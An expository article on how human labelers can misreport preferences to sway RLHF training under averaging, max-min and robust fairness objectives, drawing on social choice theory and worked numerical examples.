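# Strategic misreporting of preferences when AI training aims to be robust and fair

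## How a shared model is trained on many people's reported preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. People called labelers compare outputs two at a time, a statistical procedure turns their comparisons into a numerical score, and further training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Labelers often disagree, yet they all end up with the same model, so the training method must determine whose judgments count and for how much. This makes training a collective decision, like an election, and in both cases someone who understands how the reports determine the outcome may get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

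Strategic misreporting has been studied for decades in social choice theory, which covers rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and in mechanism design, which looks for rules that still work when people respond to incentives. Machine learning researchers took it up later, partly because of an interest in fairness. Some designers now train models to do well for whoever is worst off, or under the least favourable of several ways of weighting the people involved. This could make a model easier or harder to manipulate, depending on how comparisons, scores and weights are combined.

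### From comparisons to a policy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as well-written summaries. The result is a reference model. In the second step the reference model produces pairs of responses to the same prompts, and labelers pick the better response in each pair. The trainer then looks for a reward function, a numerical score r for responses, that accounts for those choices. The link between score and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

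P(labeler prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. The labeler picks A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. The trainer chooses the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

The formula estimates how strongly labelers feel from how consistently they choose, since they aren't asked directly. A labeler who picks A in 73 of 100 similar comparisons gets a gap of 1, and one who picks A every time gets a gap as large as the fitting procedure allows. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference for A just by always picking it.

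The third step adjusts the model to increase the expected reward of its responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained model, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, is called the policy.

The basic pipeline pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function to them. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best fit reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who prefer A to B 90% of the time, and the rest come from people who prefer B to A 90% of the time. A then wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05, and the policy moves towards A for everyone. Averaging the two groups'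 own reward gaps would give 1.32, so pooling choices is not the same as averaging rewards. In an experiment with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues had a majority that cared about positive sentiment and a minority that cared about brevity. The model trained on the pooled data wrote very positive sentences and ignored brevity.

### A reward function for each labeler

The alternative is to fit separate reward functions for different people or groups. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each labeler a separate set of comparisons and fit a reward function to each set. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, so a short list of weights describes a labeler's tastes. Labeler i's utility under a policy π, written J_i(π), is i's expected reward from the policy's outputs. Chakraborty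 and colleagues fit a reward function for each group instead. They do not know in advance who belongs to which group, so their algorithm alternates between sorting people into groups and refitting each group's reward function.

With separate reward functions, the designer has to choose a rule for combining them, whereas pooling left this to the volume of data. The designer also has to put them on a common scale. Only differences in reward matter in the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding a constant to someone's reward function changes none of that person's predicted choices. The constant is also harmless in a sum with fixed weights, since it raises every policy's total equally. But if training maximises the minimum reward, the constant can determine whose reward function sets that minimum. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that if one reward function is lower than all the others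 for every response, training for the worst-off will largely follow that one and neglect the rest. They normalise each reward function first; others subtract its lowest value, or standardise by mean and spread. Any such correction is calculated from the labeler's own reports, so changing those reports can also change the correction.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to combine utilities is the averaging objective: fix a weight w_i for each labeler and maximise the sum of w_i J_i. The trouble is where the weights come from. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that designers often do not know the right ones in practice. A designer in that position can write down a weight set W, the collection of all weightings that seem admissible, and train for the least favourable of them:

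maximise over π the minimum over w in W of Σ w_i J_i(π)

Here the weights are never negative and add up to one. This is the robust objective, and several familiar ideas of fairness are special cases of it. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives these ideas from a game based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance. One player creates a world, and an opponent then decides which inhabitant the creator will become. Shrinking W restricts the opponent's choices.

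If W contains a single weighting, the opponent has no choice and the objective is plain averaging. If W contains every weighting, the opponent puts all the weight on the person with the lowest utility, because no weighted average can fall below its smallest term. The result is the max-min objective, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person.

An intermediate case caps the weight any one labeler may carry. The opponent assigns weight to the worst-off labeler up to the cap, then to the next worst-off, and so on until the weight runs out. In finance, the resulting quantity is called conditional value at risk. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the smallest weighted sum when each weight is at most p/α, where p is the ordinary probability of an outcome. For k labelers of equal standing, p is 1/k, so a cap of 1/(αk) on each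 weight gives the average utility of the worst-off fraction α. With four labelers and a cap of one half, that is the average of the bottom two. The measure equals the worst average result for any subgroup of a given size, and *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing it as a standard of fairness in 2019.

Cousins shows that if labelers' weights have a floor instead of a cap, so that each labeler must carry at least a share γ of some reference weight, the objective becomes γ times the average plus (1 − γ) times the minimum. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes a blend of this form for groups' training losses, because training for the worst group alone can lower average performance.

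The choice of W can change which policy is selected. The invented example below lists four labelers' utilities under three policies, and the last three columns give the objective's value for three weight sets.

| Policy | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Labeler 4 | Equal weights only | No weight above one half | Every weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | **6.5** | 3 | 0 |
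| B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | **4.5** | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Averaging selects policy A, the cap selects B, and max-min selects C. Under the cap, labeler 4 gets half the weight at policy B, labelers 2 and 3 share the other half, and labeler 1 gets none. These weights follow from the labelers' utilities rather than being chosen beforehand, and the trainer knows those utilities only from the labelers' reports.

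More generally, when the trainer can vary the policy smoothly and W has no gaps, a classical minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. Both Cousins and Wang et al. rely on this theorem. The robust solution then also solves an ordinary averaging problem for one particular set of weights, called the effective weights. For the max-min case, Wang et al. give an explicit formula in which the policy is proportional to the product of the policies that would suit each preference alone, each raised to the power of its effective weight. A labeler facing an averaging objective can change the reward function that goes with a known weight, while one facing a robust objective can also change the weight.

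### Strategy, sabotage and error

Strategic misreporting means reporting preferences other than one's own to get a policy one prefers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats labelers as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, which assumes something about their motives as well as their knowledge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a wider range of labelers, who may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, or may be there because of how a platform hires. An ideologically motivated labeler who answers sincerely is not misreporting, so any problem in that case comes from who was hired.

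A saboteur wants the model to be worse for other people. Researchers who study corrupted feedback assume such an adversary, typically one who controls some fraction of the data, and examine how much damage an algorithm can withstand. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish that work from their own. The distinction affects the remedy, because a rule that makes honesty the best strategy removes a strategic labeler's reason to lie but would, at best, get a saboteur to truthfully report a wish to do harm.

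People can misreport their preferences unintentionally, because they tire, misread, or answer according to whatever they saw last. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses express no preference at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors, which average out with more data, but more data does not correct errors that lean in one direction.

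Theorists often set estimation error aside to study incentives more clearly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does so explicitly, taking the reported preferences as given and studying only how to combine them, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues also deal with the noise in estimating them.

### What it means for a rule to be strategyproof

A training rule is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write D_i for the comparisons that labeler i gives when truthful, D′_i for those given under some misreport, D_others for everyone else's comparisons, and π(·) for the policy that the training produces. The condition in Kleine Buening and colleagues is that, for every labeler, every misreport and every possible D_others,

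J_i(π(D_i, D_others)) ≥ J_i(π(D′_i, D_others))

on average over the chance element in i's answers. The utility J_i on both sides is the true one. This is a strong demand, since it has to hold even when the others are lying, but it frees labelers from having to guess what anybody else will do. Economists call truthfulness a dominant strategy in such a case.

The approximate version subtracts a small amount ε from the right-hand side, so a misreport can gain at most ε. This limit is more reassuring if ε is small relative to the utilities at stake and if people are unlikely to lie for a gain of that size.

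In this model, a labeler misreports by answering as if they had a different reward function. To separate strategy from error, the definition excludes flipping individual answers afterwards, because a labeler who did that might only be correcting random mistakes.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the main limit on strategyproof rules. Their result covers rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return a single winner without using chance, provided that the rule accepts every possible ranking and at least three options can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

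The Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher a voter ranks it, can reward misreporting. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that a common variant of RLHF favours responses much as a Borda count would. Suppose voters rank four options, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order. Alice's true ranking is a, b, c, d, while Bob and Carol both prefer c, b, d, a. Honest ballots give c 7 points and b 6, so c wins. If Alice instead submits b, a, d, c, then b gets 7 points and c gets 6, so her second choice wins instead of her third.

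One proof of the theorem is short enough to sketch for two voters. For any fixed ranking by the first voter, the second voter has a menu of outcomes they could bring about by changing their ballot. A strategyproof rule must always give the second voter their favourite item on this menu, since otherwise they would submit whichever ballot produced it. With three or more possible winners and no restriction on rankings, the menu either has exactly one item whatever the first voter reports, or always contains every possible winner. If it has one item, that item is always the first voter's favourite, so the first voter is a dictator. If it contains every possible winner, the second voter always gets their favourite and is therefore the dictator.

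Relaxing any one of the theorem's conditions may make a strategyproof rule possible. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. If the rule may use chance, random dictatorship is also strategyproof. It draws one labeler by fixed probabilities and follows that labeler's report. A report matters only if its author is drawn, and an honest report then gets the author's favourite option. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the theorem to RLHF by showing that a strategyproof training algorithm would yield a strategyproof voting rule. The remaining way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the preferences that people can have.

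### The median on a line

Suppose the options lie on a line and each person has one ideal point, with options getting worse for them the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is then strategyproof and not dictatorial. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who build a training algorithm around the median, trace this result to a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin.

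For example, three labelers might have to decide how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal points are 2, 5 and 9, and the third considers reporting 10.

| Rule | Outcome if all are honest | Outcome if the third reports 10 | Third labeler's distance from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.33 | 5.67 | falls from 3.67 to 3.33 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 5.5 | 6 | falls from 3.5 to 3 |
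| Median | 5 | 5 | stays at 4 |

The lie helps the third labeler under the first two rules but not under the median. That labeler's report is already above the median, so raising it further changes nothing. Only a report below 5 would move the median, and it would move it down, away from 9. Similarly, the labeler at 2 could only move the median up, away from 2, and the labeler at 5 already has the ideal outcome.

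All three rules correspond to objectives from the theory above. If utility falls in proportion to distance, the max-min objective selects the midpoint of the extremes, because it minimizes the largest distance. Maximizing the equal-weight average of the same utilities selects the median. If utility falls with the square of distance, maximizing average utility selects the average position. So an averaging objective can be strategyproof or manipulable on this line, depending on the shape of the utilities, while the max-min objective selects the manipulable midpoint in both cases. If the person at the top exaggerates by one point, the midpoint moves by half a point and the average by a third of a point.

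Moulin also generalized the median. A designer can add fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and take the median of them all. Two phantoms at 0 change the outcome in the example to 2, the lowest real vote, while phantoms at 6 and 7 change it to 6. Among rules that use only ideal points and treat everyone alike, only these medians are strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences. No placement of phantoms reproduces the midpoint of the extremes, so that rule is not strategyproof.

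Language models vary in several features, and a designer can take the median report for each one separately. This remains strategyproof as long as a person's ideal level of one feature does not depend on the levels of the others. If features interact, the method may no longer be strategyproof. When preferences fall off quadratically from an ideal point and interactions are allowed, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous agreement are again dictatorships.

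## The view that favouring the worst-off rewards feigned dissatisfaction

Max-min training raises the lowest reported utility, so a labeler can gain influence by reporting a low one. This case against max-min training generalizes the example of the midpoint of the extremes, which moves when the person at one end exaggerates.

Suppose a model answers formally with probability q and casually otherwise. One group gets utility 1 from formal answers and 0 from casual ones, and a rival group has the reverse tastes. With honest reports, the max-min policy sets q = 1/2, and each group gets 1/2. If the formal group instead reports that formal answers give it only 0.5, the reported utilities are 0.5q and 1 − q. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 2/3, so the formal group's true utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Its effective weight also rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because formal and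 casual answers have equal weighted sums of reported utility when the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

The same report would backfire under an averaging objective with equal weights. Formal answers would average 0.25 and casual ones 0.5, so the model would always be casual. Max-min gives people who report a small stake much more influence than averaging does.

If the formal group went further and reported 0.1, the model would be formal 91% of the time. If the casual group then also reported 0.1, the model would go back to being formal half the time. Neither group would have gained anything, but each would still have a reason to report a lower number.

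### How MaxMin-RLHF finds the worst-off group

The best-known training method of this kind is MaxMin-RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues start from comparisons that record who made them, and they fix the number of groups in advance. Each group begins with a rough reward function, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each person, calculate how probable that person's choices would be under each group's reward function. Assign the person to the group that makes them most probable.
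2. Refit each group's reward function to the comparisons of the people now in it. Repeat from step 1 until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate the expected reward of the current policy for each group, and find the group with the lowest.
4. Adjust the policy to increase that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Repeat from step 3.

Each adjustment in step 4 uses only one group's reward function. The lowest group gets every adjustment until it overtakes another group, which then gets the next one. Over a long run, a group's share of the adjustments is its effective weight. In the example above, the formal group would get about half of them if it were honest and two-thirds if it reported 0.5. Step 3 does not depend on the number of people in a group, so a group of three has the same claim as a group of three hundred.

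This indifference to group size is the method's main attraction when people are honest. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 users, half from each of two groups with different tastes, and the algorithm had sorted them all into the correct groups after four rounds. For one pair of groups, the resulting model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward function, using data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one, won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. None of the simulated users misreported their preferences, so the experiment measured the benefit of max-min training but didn't test its resistance to manipulation.

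### A lie that works

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, using an example with two labelers and two possible outputs, a and b. Each output has two features, say, directness and reassurance, and a labeler's reward is again a weighted sum of them. Labeler 1 has true weights (1, 0) and so cares only about directness, while labeler 2 has true weights (1/2, 1/2).

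| | Output a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Output b, features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest: (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest: (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower of the two | **1/2** | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1, misreporting: (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower of the two after the misreport | 0 | **3/8** |

When both labelers report honestly, the trainer selects a, and each gets 1/2. Labeler 1, who is in fact indifferent to reassurance, then claims to dislike it. This lowers the reported utility of a from 1/2 to 0 and leaves b unchanged. The trainer switches to b, and labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

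Labeler 2's welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Average welfare rises from 1/2 to 9/16, so a designer who cared only about the average would welcome the change. But the lie defeats the purpose of max-min, which is to protect whoever does worst.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the trainer has enough data to estimate the reported rewards perfectly. They also leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and their policy always gives the same output. Language models usually sample their answers, however. If the policy can mix a and b, the report (1, −1) leads to b only 4/7 of the time, and labeler 1 gets about 0.64 instead of 0.75.

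Labeler 1 can do better with a simpler lie. Reporting (0.1, 0) preserves the true ranking of the outputs but shrinks every utility to a tenth of its true size, 0.05 for a and 0.075 for b. Labeler 1 now appears worse off than labeler 2 under any mixture, so to raise the minimum the trainer must give labeler 1 as much as possible, and it selects b every time.

When utilities are positive and the trainer treats the reported ones as true, shrinking them in this way can never hurt the labeler, leaving aside ties. The max-min policy balances the labeler's reported utility against the lowest utility among everyone else. Smaller reports shift that balance towards policies that give the labeler higher true utility. This holds whatever the others report, so the labeler does not need to know their preferences.

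### Zero as a veto

Designers may try to limit such lies by confining reported utilities to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. But if the trainer must select a single output, any labeler can in effect veto an output by reporting 0 for it. An output's score is the lowest utility anyone reports for it, so one 0 gives it the worst possible score. In the invented example below, three labelers each have a favourite, all of them find S acceptable, and nobody wants T.

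| Output | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest reports select S. If labeler 1 reports 1 for P and 0 for everything else, only P has a score above 0, so P wins. Labeler 1 goes from 0.6 to 1, while labeler 3 drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Labeler 1 can veto the other outputs because the weight set lets all the weight fall on one person. If each person's weight were capped, a zero would lower an output's score but would not rule it out by itself.

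The other labelers can do the same. If all three report 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, every output scores 0, including T, so the scores no longer protect the worst-off and the choice depends on how ties are broken. A random draw among the five outputs would give each labeler 0.42 on average, well below the 0.6 each received when all were honest. If the trainer breaks ties by the highest total, the result is a plurality vote, in which the output with the most first places wins.

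A policy that can mix outputs avoids the tie. Given the same three reports, it would produce P, Q and R with probability one third each, and every labeler would get 0.5. This resembles random dictatorship, except that an output favoured by many people would be no more likely than one favoured by a single person.

### Votes, judgments and goods

Researchers in social choice theory have found the same weakness in settings without language models. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, consider a local government that must choose one event for each of several months. Residents list the events they would object to each month, and how badly a resident fares is measured by the number of months in which they object to the chosen event.

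Minimising the total number of objections can be strategyproof. For example, if a government picks the event with the fewest objections each month and breaks ties by a fixed order, no single resident can gain by misreporting. A false objection can only count against an event the resident doesn't mind, and withholding a true objection can only help an event the resident dislikes.

Minimising the cost to the worst-off resident is never strategyproof, however ties are broken. Take three residents, three events and two months. In the first month, everyone objects to events 2 and 3. In the second, resident 1 objects to event 1, resident 2 to event 2, and resident 3 to event 3. The best plans hold event 1 in the first month and leave one resident unhappy in the second. Suppose the tie-break makes that resident 1. Resident 1 can then pretend to object to event 1 in the first month as well, and so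 appears to suffer whatever happens that month. Holding event 1 again in the second month would now give resident 1 two reported objections, so the government has to choose event 2 or 3, and resident 1 gets a plan with nothing to object to. (The example printed in the paper contains a slip, which this version corrects.)

This contrast is the clearest evidence that concern for the worst-off can itself create the incentive to lie, because the people, the options and the form of the reports are the same under both rules. But it depends on the reports being yes-or-no. Residents cannot report how strongly they object, so they cannot exaggerate it, and averaging is vulnerable to that kind of exaggeration. Groups can also manipulate the rule that minimises total objections. Suppose three residents each object to event 1 in a different month, while two others object to event 2 in all three months.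 Honest reports select event 1 every month, by one objection to two. If the three all claim to object to event 1 every month, the rule selects event 2 every month, which none of them objects to.

In judgment aggregation, people give yes-or-no answers to several connected questions, and the group must adopt a consistent set of answers. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, assume that people want the group's answers to differ from their own on as few questions as possible. They prove that no strategyproof rule can always minimise the largest number of differences any person has.

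The proof uses six questions and allows only four sets of answers: 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111, where 1 means yes. Suppose one person's honest answers are 000000 and another's are 111000. The egalitarian choice is 110000, which differs from the first person's answers on two questions and from the second's on one. If the second person reports 111111 instead, 110000 appears to differ from their answers on four questions. The rule now selects 111000, which appears to differ from each person's answers on three, and the second person gets exactly the answers they wanted.

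Botan and colleagues also found that under any rule that minimises the largest number of differences, nobody can gain by abstaining or by reversing all their answers. Successful lies exaggerate a person's real position, as 111111 does, rather than contradict it. Rules that try to make everyone equally satisfied offer neither protection.

The third setting is the division of goods that cannot be split. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (Psomas and Verma, 2022) uses a weaker standard than strategyproofness, one that rules out only obvious lies. A lie is obvious if it improves the best or the worst result a person could get, across everything the others might report. Someone who knows nothing about the others could still recognise such a lie as attractive.

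They prove that every rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person is open to obvious manipulation. Such a rule first gives as many people as possible something they value. Suppose two people are dividing two items, and one of them values the items at 0.6 and 0.4. If this person is honest, the worst result is 0.4, which happens when the other person claims to want only the better item. If this person also claims to value only the better item, the rule must give them that item whenever the other person would accept the remaining one. If both claim to want only the better item, the tie-break decides who gets it. For the person it favours, lying raises the worst result from 0.4 to 0.6.

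Maximising total utility passes this test only in some cases. Psomas and Verma scale each person's values to add up to one and find that the rule is also obviously manipulable with two people. With three or more people and a suitable tie-break it is not, though the reason offers little reassurance. Others can outbid a person on every item whether or not that person is honest, so the worst result is zero either way and lying cannot improve it. The rule is still not strategyproof, since someone who knows what the others will report can gain by lying.

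Goods also differ from model behaviour because each item goes to one person, while all labelers share the same policy. The votes on events match training more closely and show the stronger contrast between the two objectives.

### Whether comparisons can convey dissatisfaction

In all these examples, people report how satisfied they would be, or something close to it. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so it isn't clear how a labeler could use them to express a low level of satisfaction.

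This objection has some force against MaxMin-RLHF as published. The algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards without first putting them on a common scale, so which group appears worst off depends partly on the starting point of the fitting. A labeler may be unable to control the starting point, but the designer still cannot be confident that the algorithm is helping the right group.

Max-min is meaningful only if the designer has some basis for setting the levels of labelers' rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the features, so an output with no directness and no reassurance has reward 0, and the weights determine the reward of every other output. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* sets 0 at the utility of choosing between the two options at random. A designer can also subtract each labeler's lowest reward, and can then divide by the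 range so that everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1.

Which lies work depends heavily on the method. The table below shows how often a max-min policy that could mix outputs a and b would produce b, labeler 1's favourite. Labeler 2 is honest throughout, and the corrections use only these two outputs.

| How the trainer sets levels | Labeler 1 honest: (1, 0) | Exaggerated: (1, −1) | Shrunk: (0.1, 0) |
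|---|---|---|---|
| From the features | 0% | 57% | 100% |
| Subtract the lowest reward | 33% | 14% | 83% |
| Subtract the lowest and divide by the range | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When comparing a and b, labeler 1 picks b 56% of the time if honest, 68% under the exaggerated report, and about 51% under the shrunk report. The trainer also needs comparisons among other outputs to estimate both weights. Labelers can therefore convey dissatisfaction without stating how satisfied they are. If they choose almost at random, every difference looks small, so they seem to gain little from any output and appear badly off. Careless answers would look the same, so max-min training could accidentally favour inattentive labelers.

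Once the trainer subtracts the lowest reward, labelers do worse by exaggerating their preferences and better by feigning indifference. The same is true under the coin-toss baseline for labelers who do better than a coin toss, because shrinking every difference to a tenth also shrinks their apparent gain to a tenth. Labelers who do worse than a coin toss benefit from exaggerating instead, because it makes their losses look larger.

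Dividing by the range removes both lies when there are only two outputs, since all that remains is which one the labeler prefers. With more outputs, a labeler can still misreport the ones in between. In the example with outputs P to T, everyone's honest utilities already run from 0 to 1, so this correction changes nothing. Labeler 1 can still veto everything except P if the trainer must select a single output. If the policy can mix outputs, the full veto gives labeler 1 a true utility of 0.59, slightly below the 0.6 from honesty. A more moderate lie, reporting 1 for P, 0.52 for S and 0 for the rest, yields about 0.64.

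Without rescaling, labeler 1 could report 0.1 for P and 0 for everything else, and a mixing policy would produce P every time. Rescaling and mixing together reduce that gain from 0.4 to about 0.04 in this example, although labeler 1 may have better lies available. This seriously qualifies the case against max-min and suggests that much of the danger comes from taking reported levels at face value. But rescaling doesn't remove the problem in general. In Psomas and Verma's division of goods, the values have a fixed total, and people still gain by assigning all of it to one item.

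### Whether one person can form a group

When every labeler has a separate reward function, a single person can be the worst off. MaxMin-RLHF works with groups instead, which dilutes any one person's lie. Suppose a group has thirty members and the honest ones pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If one member answers at random, the gap falls only to 0.96. This makes the group look slightly less satisfied, and the member will gain slightly from any extra weight the group receives.

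A group could achieve much more if all its members feigned dissatisfaction, and they might not need to organise. Groups are defined by similar tastes, so a lie that helps one member tends to help the others. Each member has a small incentive to distort their answers in the same direction, and the effects add up. But the individual gain may be too small to be worth the trouble, particularly for a paid labeler who will never use the model.

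One person could gain far more influence by being treated as a separate group. This is difficult if the designer has allowed for exactly as many groups as exist, because giving one person a reward function would force two real groups to share another, worsening the fit to everyone else's choices. But designers have to guess the number of groups. If they allow for too many, a spare reward function may go to one person with unusual answers or to a few people acting together. Step 3 of the algorithm ignores group size, so that one person would count as much as a group of thirty.

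Designers could set a minimum group size or give larger groups more weight. Either would make manipulation harder but would also reduce the protection of small minorities, which is the main reason for using max-min.

### Whether a profitable lie is hard to find

Some profitable lies may be too hard to find. Elkind and colleagues consider a government that minimises the cost to the worst-off resident and breaks ties by a fixed order. They show that deciding whether a resident has any profitable lie is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete problems, which themselves have no known efficient solution. Part of the difficulty is that testing a single lie requires working out which plan the government would choose, which is itself hard. The corresponding hardness question for Botan and colleagues' egalitarian rules was still open when they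 wrote.

This kind of hardness is weak protection. It means that no efficient method is likely to work in every case, but a typical case may still be easy. Botan and colleagues describe how existing software for logical problems can check whether a given person could benefit from lying. A labeler also doesn't need to find the best lie, or prove that one exists, to try something likely to help.

The difficulty of misreporting also depends partly on the form of the reports. Residents who can only object or not object must search through combinations of false objections. Labelers whose choices convey how much they care can make every difference between options look smaller by answering less consistently, which takes no calculation if the trainer does not rescale their rewards.

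## The view that averaging is just as open to exaggeration

Averaging also rewards exaggeration, though the examples so far might seem to favour it over max-min training. An averaging objective adds up reported utilities, so labelers who overstate how much they care count for more in the sum. On this view, any rule that responds to the size of people's reported preferences gives them a reason to misstate it, so the problem doesn't come from concern for the worst-off. The choice of rule only determines the direction in which people misreport.

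### The same lie under averaging

Kleine Buening and colleagues test Pessimistic Social Welfare, an averaging method that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, against the lie that defeats MaxMin-RLHF. The method estimates a reward function for each labeler and looks for the policy with the highest total, scoring each policy cautiously to guard against estimation error. With enough data, this caution makes no difference and the method maximises total reported utility.

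The two outputs have the same features as before, but labeler 2 now cares only about the second feature.

| | Output a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Output b, features (3/4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest: (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest: (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | **1** | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, misreporting: (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the misreport | 1/2 | **3/4** |

The lie raises labeler 1's true utility from 1/2 to 3/4. Labeler 2's utility drops from 1/2 to 0, and average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Allowing the policy to mix outputs reduced the effect of this lie under max-min, but it would not help here, because a sum with fixed weights is highest at a single output unless there is a tie. The policy therefore switches entirely from a to b.

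Labeler 1 could also keep the true ranking and overstate the strength of the preference. A report of (3, 0) gives a total of 2 for a and 2.25 for b. The advantageous misreport here is an exaggeration, whereas under max-min it was an understatement.

A trainer might respond by limiting the size of a labeler's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. That wouldn't be enough here, because the report (0.45, −0.89) is no larger than the honest one and still makes b win, by about 0.34 to 0.28.

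### A feature that matters to nobody

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy nearly all of the labelers' welfare under this method by claiming a strong interest in a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about.

Suppose there are eleven labelers and the trainer accepts weights of size up to 10. Labeler 1 cares only about formality and the other ten care only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares whether answers rhyme. Output a is brief, while output b is slightly formal and rhymes a lot.

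| | Output a: brevity 0.990 | Output b: formality 0.1, rhyme 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten others together | 9.90 | 0 |
| Labeler 1, honest: formality 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | **9.90** | 0.10 |
| Labeler 1, misreporting: rhyme 10 | 0 | 9.95 |
| Total after the misreport | 9.90 | **9.95** |

The trainer switches to b, and true total utility falls from 9.90 to 0.10. Labeler 1 gains only 0.10. The other labelers cannot offset the claim by answering honestly, because they have no preference about rhyme to report.

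The general construction works the same way. Let B be the largest permitted size of a labeler's weights, L the largest size of an output's features, and ε a small number. Of the k labelers, the k − 1 honest ones each give the first feature a weight of B/(k − 1). Output a has √(L² − 2ε²) of that feature, so their combined utility from it is B√(L² − 2ε²). Output b has ε of the feature that labeler 1 likes and √(L² − ε²) of the feature nobody cares about. By reporting a weight of B on the irrelevant feature, labeler 1 claims a utility of B√(L² − ε²) from b, which is always slightly more than the others' total for a. As ε shrinks, welfare under honest reporting approaches BL and welfare after the lie approaches zero.

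The result depends on the honest labelers having mild preferences. Their weights are so small that together they count only as much as one person at the limit. If the ten in the example each gave brevity a weight of 10, *a* would score 99 and the lie would fail.

The proof also adds up utilities, although Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average. Under their definition, the loss is about BL/k, which shrinks as the number of labelers grows. So one person can eliminate almost all of the others' potential gain, but only when that gain is small compared with what the trainer allows a labeler to claim.

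### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Both examples involve a separate reward function for each labeler. The basic pipeline instead pools everyone's comparisons, which limits how much any one labeler can exaggerate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when answers depend on something the trainer does not record, such as who gave them, the fitted reward function ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that a labeler prefers an output to another one. This is the voting rule described earlier, on a different scale.

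The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any shape. Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood adjusts each output's score until its predicted win rate against the others matches its actual win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An output that wins more often therefore gets a higher score.

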